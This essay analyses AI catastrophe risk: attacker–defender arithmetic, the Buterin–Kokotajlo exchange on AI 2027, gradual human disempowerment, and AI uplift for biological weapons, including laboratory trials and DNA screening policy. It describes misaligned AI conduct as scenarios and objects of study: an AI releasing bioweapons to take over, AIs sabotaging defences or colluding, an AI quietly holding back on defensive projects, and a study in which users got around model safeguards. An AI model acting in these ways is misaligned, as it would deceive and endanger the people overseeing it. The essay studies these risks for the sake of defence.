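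*Robust to what?*, an opinion essay from Torchbearer Community, offers a reason to expect such a one-sided result. It argues that society is robust only to what it has already met, and that every system relies on "hidden invariants", conditions that nobody tests because they have always held.

The HIV drug ritonavir is the essay's main example. Abbott began selling it in 1996 and understood its manufacture well. In 1998 the molecule appeared in a second crystal form that barely dissolved, so the capsules stopped working. Each new crystal seeded more, and staff probably carried traces from the Chicago plant to one in Italy. Before long neither plant could make the original form. Abbott had relied on the drug dissolving without knowing that it might stop.

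People usually find such assumptions by accident. Evolution searches the possibilities slowly, and scientists search mostly near what they already know, as with the recent warnings about mirror life. A superintelligence could search much faster and more widely, and could find failures that people have not imagined and so cannot prepare for.

This is a good argument against confidence, but its examples are all assumptions that failed or might fail. Nobody has counted the assumptions that held under pressure, so the examples don't show how many fatal ones remain. Abbott also recovered by developing a new gel capsule, which took years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Defenders can also search for weaknesses, although finding one is often quicker than fixing it.

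The essay also points out that no program can detect all malicious code, because the general problem is mathematically undecidable. This does not stop engineers from proving that a particular program lacks a particular kind of flaw, which may be enough for the controls of a power station.

Whether a superintelligence would win is an open question. A reviewer for Lawfare calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven, partly because they do not settle whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its makers', would overthrow humanity. An AI that plans better than any person would not automatically have factories, electricity or the results of experiments that take months to run.

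### The arithmetic of weak points

Attackers have an advantage that doesn't depend on superintelligence, since a defender has to protect every point and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a society has 500 weak points, each open to attack with probability 1%, independently of the rest. The probability that at least one is open is

P = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A defender who is 99% reliable at every point still has a 99.3% chance of a gap somewhere. To bring that below 10%, the defender would have to cut the chance of a gap at each point from 1% to about 0.02%.

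The calculation assumes that the points are independent, that attempts are free and that one success is enough. Changing those assumptions, or adding layers of defence, changes the answer a great deal. The numbers below are illustrative:

| Change to the example | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least one point is open | 99.3% |
| A second layer that fails 10% of the time | An attacker can get through both layers somewhere | 39% |
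| Two such extra layers | An attacker can get through all three somewhere | 4.9% |
| Defenders have a 5% chance of stopping the attacker after each failed attempt | One attacker succeeds before defenders stop him | 17% |
| Serious harm requires ten open points | At least ten points are open | 3% |
| All 500 points share one weakness | Every point is open at once | 1% |

Extra layers help this much only if they fail independently. A second approval for large payments adds little if the same fake voice can fool both managers. Detection also loses much of its value when there are many attackers. If twenty attackers work separately, each with a 17% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is back above 90%. Bostrom makes the same point about any action that many people could each take alone. Some attackers can also practise without alerting anyone, for example on their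 own copy of a program.

In the last row, the average number of open points stays at five, even though sharing one weakness lowers the chance of any gap from 99.3% to 1%. The harm now comes all at once, because a shared flaw gives a 1% chance that all 500 points are open together. If the points were independent, even fifty simultaneous openings would be practically impossible. This common-mode failure is the kind that matters most for civilisation, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly want analysts to check for shared vulnerabilities before claiming that blocking one route has reduced the overall risk.

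The ability to recover does not lower the 99.3%, but it affects how much that figure matters. If criminals break into one of 500 water utilities, the other 499 keep running and can lend engineers to the one attacked. A contagious pathogen, however, can spread everywhere from a single release. The simple calculation is therefore much more worrying for harms that spread by themselves than for those an attacker has to repeat in each place.

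### Could defenders with slightly weaker AI survive?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI named Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Vitalik Buterin wrote a critique that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

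Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but accepts its pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the scenario. He argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install air filters.

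On biological attack, Buterin suggests that better air could cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, immediate notice of infection threefold, and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, which he estimates is enough to stop measles from spreading. The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes wide adoption and little overlap between the measures' effects. But he also argues that defences needn't be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

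Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than his scenario and that a friendly AI could foil any particular plan if it prepared in time, but he doubts there would be a friendly AI. The scenario's worse ending does not cover what happens to rival companies, but he imagines the leading companies absorbing or defeating them. The AIs needed to build the defences would then be the ones planning the attack, and they would sabotage the work. He fears that even an honest rival would lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson, who joined the discussion but did not write *AI 2027*, thought six months would matter less because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

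Buterin expects defenders to eventually win against hackers, because developers with good bug-finding AI can remove flaws before releasing their software. He cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled the figures. Kokotajlo replies that secure software would not be enough, because France could protect its power grid from every intrusion and still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China.

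Buterin worries less about persuasion than many others do, because people could have their own AI to warn them when a stronger one was manipulating them. He thinks it might be enough to protect politicians, officials and key programmers. Kokotajlo asks where people would get a loyal AI, since in the *AI 2027* scenario the leading American AI and its Chinese rival are both misaligned and no other company is close. Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, thought being able to tell by 2028 whether an AI was aligned might matter more than being able to build an aligned one as capable as a human.

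The two also partly disagree about policy. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep", protecting potential victims rather than hunting attackers, because an AI could take over a central security system and use it for attack. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't put everyone in body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the most powerful AIs at any time must be trustworthy, and he wants international regulation of advanced AI. But he agrees that a single dominant AI would be dangerous, that hostility to open-source AI carries risks, and that slower progress would help defenders.

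Both men therefore think defenders could stop a given attack if they had trustworthy AI close to the frontier, but they disagree about whether anyone would have it. The four-month lag of open-weight models is an encouraging sign that defenders could have AI close to the frontier, but it doesn't show that they could trust it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, warned that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might do better by informing on the others.

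### What to look for before a catastrophe

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The complaint has some force, because nobody can safely stage a contest with a superintelligence. But if defence cannot keep up, there should be signs of it before any such contest.

Software offers the clearest test of whether defence can keep up. If Buterin is right, each new model should find fewer serious flaws in well-maintained critical programs, because earlier models will have helped remove them. If attackers have the lasting advantage, new models should keep finding serious flaws in code that earlier models had already checked. The breaches by AI agents in 2026 do not settle the question, since agents can break into badly defended systems even if good defence is possible.

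Researchers could also run contests on isolated networks between an attacking AI and defenders whose AI is four, eight or twelve months older. Kokotajlo's view implies that the defenders will lose even if they have time to prepare, and that a lag of a few months will matter more as AI progress accelerates. Similar tests could show whether AI is reducing the number of people and the skill needed to cause mass harm, as a type 1 vulnerability would require.

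Yudkowsky, commenting on the exchange, asked why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. This is a single example, so it is weak evidence that defences generally arrive too late. A list of new AI harms, with the dates when each harm and the first effective defence against it appeared, would show whether they do.

Davidson proposed a check for sabotage. A company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the AI repeatedly missed excellent ideas that the experts found, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo expects the result to be too ambiguous for a company to act on, because an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it.

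These tests could weaken Buterin's optimism more than Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. His case would be seriously weakened if defenders with slightly older AI kept losing. But if those defenders kept winning, Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that a superintelligence would be different, unless they had said beforehand how large a gap in ability they expected defences to survive.

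## The case that the damage is gradual and needs no attack

People could lose control of their civilisation even if defenders repelled every attack. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have. A ministry lets AI draft its regulations because the drafts are good and arrive sooner. A lonely man talks to an AI companion because it is available for as long as he likes. Each of these choices has a sensible reason, and nobody is trying to weaken human influence. Some researchers think enough choices like these could permanently end that influence.

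### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, such as the takeover Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

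The trigger can be small because earlier disruptions have already done most of the damage. Suppose each disruption permanently removes 3% of a society's capacity to absorb the next one. After twenty disruptions, the society can absorb a shock only 54% as large as it could at the start (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Everyday services may have returned to normal after each one, so a measure of lost service would show twenty successful recoveries.

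Kasirzadeh's scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together, governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

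This account of how old damage could make a blackout much worse is plausible, but it is less convincing about why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the global spread of COVID-19. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Her scenario also relies on an attack to trigger the collapse, although her definition would allow an accident to trigger it.

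### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose power without anything having to collapse. Nora Ammann, who proposed the coalition of people and AI systems, is a co-author. Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately: they vote, strike and choose what to buy. But these systems also need people's work, attention and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this matters more. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

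In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved into others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, workers may have no other tasks to move into, and a firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Students who see this coming have less reason to train for the threatened jobs, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

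Culture has depended on people to spread it, which has limited how harmful ideas can become, because a creed that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. AI systems could go on producing and spreading such a creed without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

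### A state that no longer relies on taxing wages

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gives citizens bargaining power. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses about 7% of its revenue, which ministers should notice. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government taxes AI companies so heavily that wage earners provide only 5% of revenue. The same protest then costs the government 0.5% of its revenue. Elections still take place and the constitution hasn't changed, but citizens have lost most of their financial leverage. The government also has less reason to pay for schools, because educated workers no longer bring in much tax.

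Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments become more independent of people whose money they don't need. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive for a long time after a government becomes less dependent on its citizens' taxes, though Norway does still tax wages. Oil states still need human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI could remove that check too.

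Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would replace lost wages, but it would also make citizens dependent on the state just when the state had less need of them. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complains that people keep moving the problem between the economy, the state and culture. When he says that automation will weaken workers, they answer that the state will redistribute. When he asks why it would, they answer that democratic culture will insist on it. If he then doubts that culture will hold, they look for an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the falling need for people weakens all three systems at once.

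The economy, culture and the state can also damage each other. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation. But the three can also influence each other for the better. Tom Davidson asks why they wouldn't keep each other on course, given that they start out serving people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition pushes all three in the same direction. They give good reasons to expect this push but don't estimate its strength.

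### Systems that recover but stop serving people

Someone who watched only essential services would see the three paths very differently:

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption | Many people and organisations replacing human work and judgement |
| Spread | Rapidly, through almost every system | Through clusters of connected systems, with compounding effects | Through incentives acting on the economy, culture and the state |
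| End | Sudden extinction or permanent decline | A trigger sets off an unrecoverable collapse | People permanently lose influence, with or without a collapse |
| Essential services | Fail suddenly | Recover many times, then fail | May work throughout |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually lead to extinction.

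People could gradually get less electricity even as a power grid produces more of it. Suppose a grid delivers 100 units, of which 90 go to homes, shops, hospitals and other human uses. Twenty years later it delivers 300 units, but data centres serving other AI systems have outbid everyone else, and only 60 units, or 20%, go to human uses. People get a third less electricity than before, although the grid's output has tripled and it has recovered from every storm and cyberattack.

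Resilience could even make people's position worse. Societies have tended to break down when they failed to meet basic human needs, and this has limited how long a very bad system could last. A strike is also a shock, and it works because the employer can't carry on without the strikers. An employer who can carry on has much less reason to give in. An emergency planner who measured only continuity would count the employer's ability to carry on as an improvement, so planners also have to consider whom a system serves and whether people can still change it or shut it down.

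Gradual disempowerment is hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. David Manheim raised a more basic problem in a comment on a post by GideonF (2025), *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*. Disempowerment means losing control that people have now, but writers on the subject have defined that control poorly.

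### Would people keep their property and votes?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson argues that people would keep their economic power even without wages, because humans would still own shares and other capital, and their AI systems could invest the income for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. But Davidson expects wealth to become much more concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own enough capital to bring in a significant income. His objection is therefore much less reassuring about people with little or no capital than about humanity as a whole.

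Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Another commenter, answering on his behalf, said that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still earn, but may starve if they can't. They also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Someone else objected that such rules would hold back AI systems at least as much as people. That seems right, and suggests that wealth would go to well-connected investors before it went to machines.

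Owning things may not be enough anyway. David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution. He said they could see industrialisation happening but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

Votes and offices could lose their force in a similar way. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the thirteenth century the king had a real say in customs duties and could spend the money. Today's king has almost no say, although officials still collect taxes in his name. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover.

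The objection means the analogy fails as an example of gradual change. But Charles I had trouble ruling without Parliament because he needed its consent to raise taxes, which fits Kulveit's underlying claim that power tends to go to those whose money and cooperation a ruler needs.

### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could lose power if AI did what they wanted. They could ask a truthful assistant where events were heading, and only a few dozen people would have to agree to change course. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse to let a wiser, well-meaning AI make decisions, and compares this to leaving them to a ten-year-old.

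Kulveit answers by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. A company or government will probably have built it, and by then weaker AI systems will already have changed that organisation's incentives. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, politicians may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the politicians in the first case wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

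One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might foresee the damage and accept it. A ruler or chief executive might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI could do as it pleased. Others would then feel pressure to make the same bargain, because anyone who refused might fall behind before the long-term consequences arrived. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

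Davidson tried to make the best case against his own position. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, so companies would stop offering AI that told uncomfortable truths about the future, and then come to believe their own excuses. Governments might also choose AI that justified their rivalry. He found this more convincing than he expected, but still didn't think the risk was large. AI must be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thinks that truthfulness might carry over to other questions.

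The two men disagree mainly about whether the elite would keep control. Davidson accepts that economic and political pressures could disempower most people without anyone trying to seize power, leaving a few owners and officials in charge.

### Would people let it happen?

Gradual harm gives people time to respond. Davidson thinks this is a reason to put off much of the work, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because restricting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits. If only some countries restricted it, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

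In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes the danger worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to go through. People also act on what they expect, so fear of advanced AI could produce mass movements and political conflict before the technology arrives, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

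Jedlička's criticism is a useful corrective, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask whether people would notice and organise, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed.

Past experience doesn't settle whether the theory of gradual disempowerment is right. Firms and states have competed fiercely for centuries without making people powerless, but employers and rulers needed people throughout, so the record is less reassuring than it looks. The theory depends on a society being able to run without human work, which nobody has observed.

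If the theory is right, resistance is most likely to succeed while governments and employers still need the people resisting. Dockers can close a port today by striking, but they couldn't close one that ran without them. Waiting for clearer evidence, as Davidson suggests, would therefore reduce people's power to act on it.

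## The biological domain: pandemics, crops and public health

Engineered disease comes up in nearly every argument about making society more resilient, and it is one of the few dangers for which researchers have run experiments on how much AI adds to the risk. AI's overall effect depends on whether it helps an attacker more than it helps the doctors, epidemiologists and vaccine makers who would have to respond.

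### How disease could do large-scale harm

Deliberate release gets the most attention, although successful attacks have been very rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, this is partly because the few people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the biological expertise and resources to do it. AI could supply some of the expertise. An AI agent could in principle also act on its own, but Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, found no public evidence that one had started a biological weapons project.

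Pathogens can escape from laboratories by accident. A history of such leaks, published in the medical journal BMJ and summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, describes them as not uncommon. In 2007 a livestock virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. AI could make accidents more frequent by letting more laboratories attempt risky work, or less frequent by catching mistakes in their procedures. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

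Crops and livestock are vulnerable because farmers plant huge areas with genetically similar crops and keep animals close together, so one disease can spread through most of a harvest or herd. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most of the plants shared a trait that made them susceptible. An attack on crops might cause hunger in countries that import their food, even if it killed nobody directly. Mixed varieties, seed banks and regular inspection limit the damage. The main studies of AI assistance have looked at human disease and general laboratory skills, so there is much less evidence on agriculture.

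One possible threat is an organism that existing immunity does not protect against. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things almost always use the same one. A "mirror" organism would use the other. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. Nobody had made such an organism, and the scientists expected it to take at least a decade. Wain-Hobson (2026) reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a US government policy of July 2026 prohibits creating one.

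For mirror life, restriction looks much better than hardening. Medicine would start with almost no effective treatments, whereas governments can still monitor the few laboratories advanced enough to try to create it. The US policy mostly does not restrict research done only on computers, where AI helps most, but officials plan to monitor that work.

### What AI gave novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks' access to a well-equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the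 internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance.

AI did seem to help along the way. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

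So the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

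Whether a factor of 1.4 per task is dangerous depends on how many tasks it applies to. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone who has to succeed at seven steps in a row, with a 50% chance at each, will complete them all less than 1% of the time. If AI multiplies the chance by 1.42 at two of those steps, the overall chance only doubles, to 1.6%. That supports her view that help with planning leaves the odds very low. But if AI gave the same help at every step, the overall chance would be 0.71⁷, or about 9%. A modest benefit at each step can therefore compound into a large one, provided it extends to the physical work.

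A novice's real odds of success would be lower than the trial suggests, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Would newer models do better?

The answer depends a lot on why the participants failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that seeing someone do the work mattered. But SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Newer models could correct that without any improvement in the participants' manual skill.

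Computer-based tests show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. About 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

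On a test of practical virology problems, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). Novices with AI scored about half as high as the models alone, so better training or a better interface could increase the uplift from AI even if the models stopped improving.

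However, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties in early 2025, before the laboratory trial. One of the trial's co-authors noted this in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants in the trial could use o3, but it didn't noticeably increase the number who finished. Anyone who infers laboratory danger from a benchmark score has to explain why o3 made no noticeable difference in the trial.

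Hong and colleagues caution against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Trained biologists may be the more important group, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran while testing its Mythos Preview model, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. Experts can also use specialised biological models, which the trial did not test. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses don't infect people and may one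 day treat infections, but the result shows that a skilled team can already use AI to design working viruses.

### What the developers concluded in 2026

Without newer trials, outsiders have to rely heavily on the developers' own judgements. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to the summary of the company's policy in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

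Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it applied the same protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5. In June 2026 it judged that the more powerful Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 either, but said this judgement was much less clear than those for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution. It means that a developer, which has far more test results than the public, no longer feels able to assume that a novice with the model couldn't make a weapon. This doesn't prove that a novice could, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

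The CB-2 judgements are harder to interpret because the threshold has changed. It used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the 2026 wording requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model could save an expert team years of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

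Outsiders also can't easily repeat the tests. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's "not CB-2" verdict on Mythos 5.1 and found that the verdict depended on labour-intensive tests with human participants. Such tests are probably the most informative kind, but they are slow, and Anthropic now releases models every few weeks.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026, had probably already reached CB-1. If open models lag behind by the usual four to six months in biology too, some may be close to that level by now, but this is only a guess.

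### Screening DNA orders

A dangerous biological design on a computer cannot harm anyone until someone makes it. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Most large companies already do this voluntarily, but a customer they turn away can try a less careful competitor.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the laboratory, must refuse jobs that the software hasn't authorised.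 Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and their whole institution may suffer too.

This is a real improvement on asking companies to vouch for themselves, but privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Terrorists are unlikely to have federal grants, so the policy will help against them mainly if suppliers find it simpler to screen everyone, which NTI says some may do. Bills in both houses of Congress would make screening compulsory for the whole market.

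Older benchtop machines also remain in use, and NIST may not get enough money for the work, according to experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*. Screening works best when an order resembles something known to be dangerous. According to *The Scientist*, it becomes less reliable as AI helps people design unfamiliar sequences, so the software will need regular testing against new designs.

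The United States also cannot close the gap in DNA synthesis screening alone. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends that the two countries discuss screening in their AI talks. The European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill, and Britain was considering a mandate in January 2026, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep their American customers. That would spread screening faster than a treaty could, at least among companies that export.

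The funder Sentinel Bio has set two useful targets for 2030: more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if providers meet both targets, some will still miss dangerous orders, so screening can reduce the number of successful attackers but can't be the only defence.

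The timetable is less encouraging. The policy came 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it, and it takes full effect only in October 2027, 26 months after the deadline. That delay is more than six times the four-month adaptation buffer.

### Finding an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the damage depends heavily on how soon someone detects the outbreak. Infected people shed traces of many pathogens into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill, so wastewater testing can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up. Genomic surveillance, which sequences genetic material from sewage or patients, can identify new variants. If laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a sample, they can also find pathogens they weren't looking for.

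Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every *d* days, responding *s* days sooner changes the number of infections at the start of the response by a factor of

2^(−s/d)

If infections double every three days, one infection becomes 1,024 by day 30. Health officials who respond on day 21 instead of day 30 face 128 infections, one eighth as many, because infections double three times in those nine days.

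If the response makes infections fall, the rest of the outbreak will be about an eighth as large. If it only lengthens the doubling time to six days, infections will still reach 1,024, but nine days later, on day 39 instead of day 30. Officials can also lose those nine days by arguing over whether the signal is real.

The same formula gives the extra warning time from better sensors. A system that can detect an outbreak at one eighth of the size gives nine more days of warning for this disease, or 30 more for one that doubles every ten days. Better surveillance therefore adds the least warning for the fastest-spreading diseases, when time matters most.

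Many countries expanded wastewater testing during Covid-19, but routine programmes mostly look for a short list of known diseases. Broad sequencing costs more and produces huge amounts of data, in which signs of a new threat may be faint. AI should be good at finding them. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on early detection and on faster vaccines and treatments. Its funding consists of £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

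The companies are contributing mainly computing, model credits and access, which can't collect samples or staff a public health laboratory. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports a further £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures, which may be more useful for those tasks.

### Masks, air and vaccines

A vaccine is the most powerful defence against many diseases, but in a new pandemic it would probably arrive late. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a target of 100 days. Even that would be far too slow for an unchecked outbreak that doubled every three days. In 100 days, one infection would double 33 times, producing more infections than there are people. If other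 measures stretched the doubling time to 12 days, one infection would become about 320 over the same period.

Protective equipment and cleaner air could provide that time, and they work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. Using both reduces transmission further, as in Buterin's estimate, if their effects don't overlap much. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light halve transmission, each person infects 1.5 others and the outbreak still grows. If masks halve it again, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. These measures help much less against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

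Stockpiling protective equipment and cleaning indoor air don't depend on a scientific breakthrough. Hospitals in many countries ran short of masks and gowns in 2020, and a stockpile large enough for essential workers would let them keep power, food and medical care going in a pandemic. Governments have to pay for these stocks in advance and replace them when they expire. Cleaner air requires changes to millions of buildings, and most countries regulate drinking water much more strictly than the air in schools and offices.

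AI can help design vaccines and might shorten trials, but it can't install air filters in classrooms. The main advantage an attacker might have is that defenders need factories, builders and budgets. But the attacker also has to do physical work, and so far AI-assisted novices have failed at that stage.

### Which view the evidence supports

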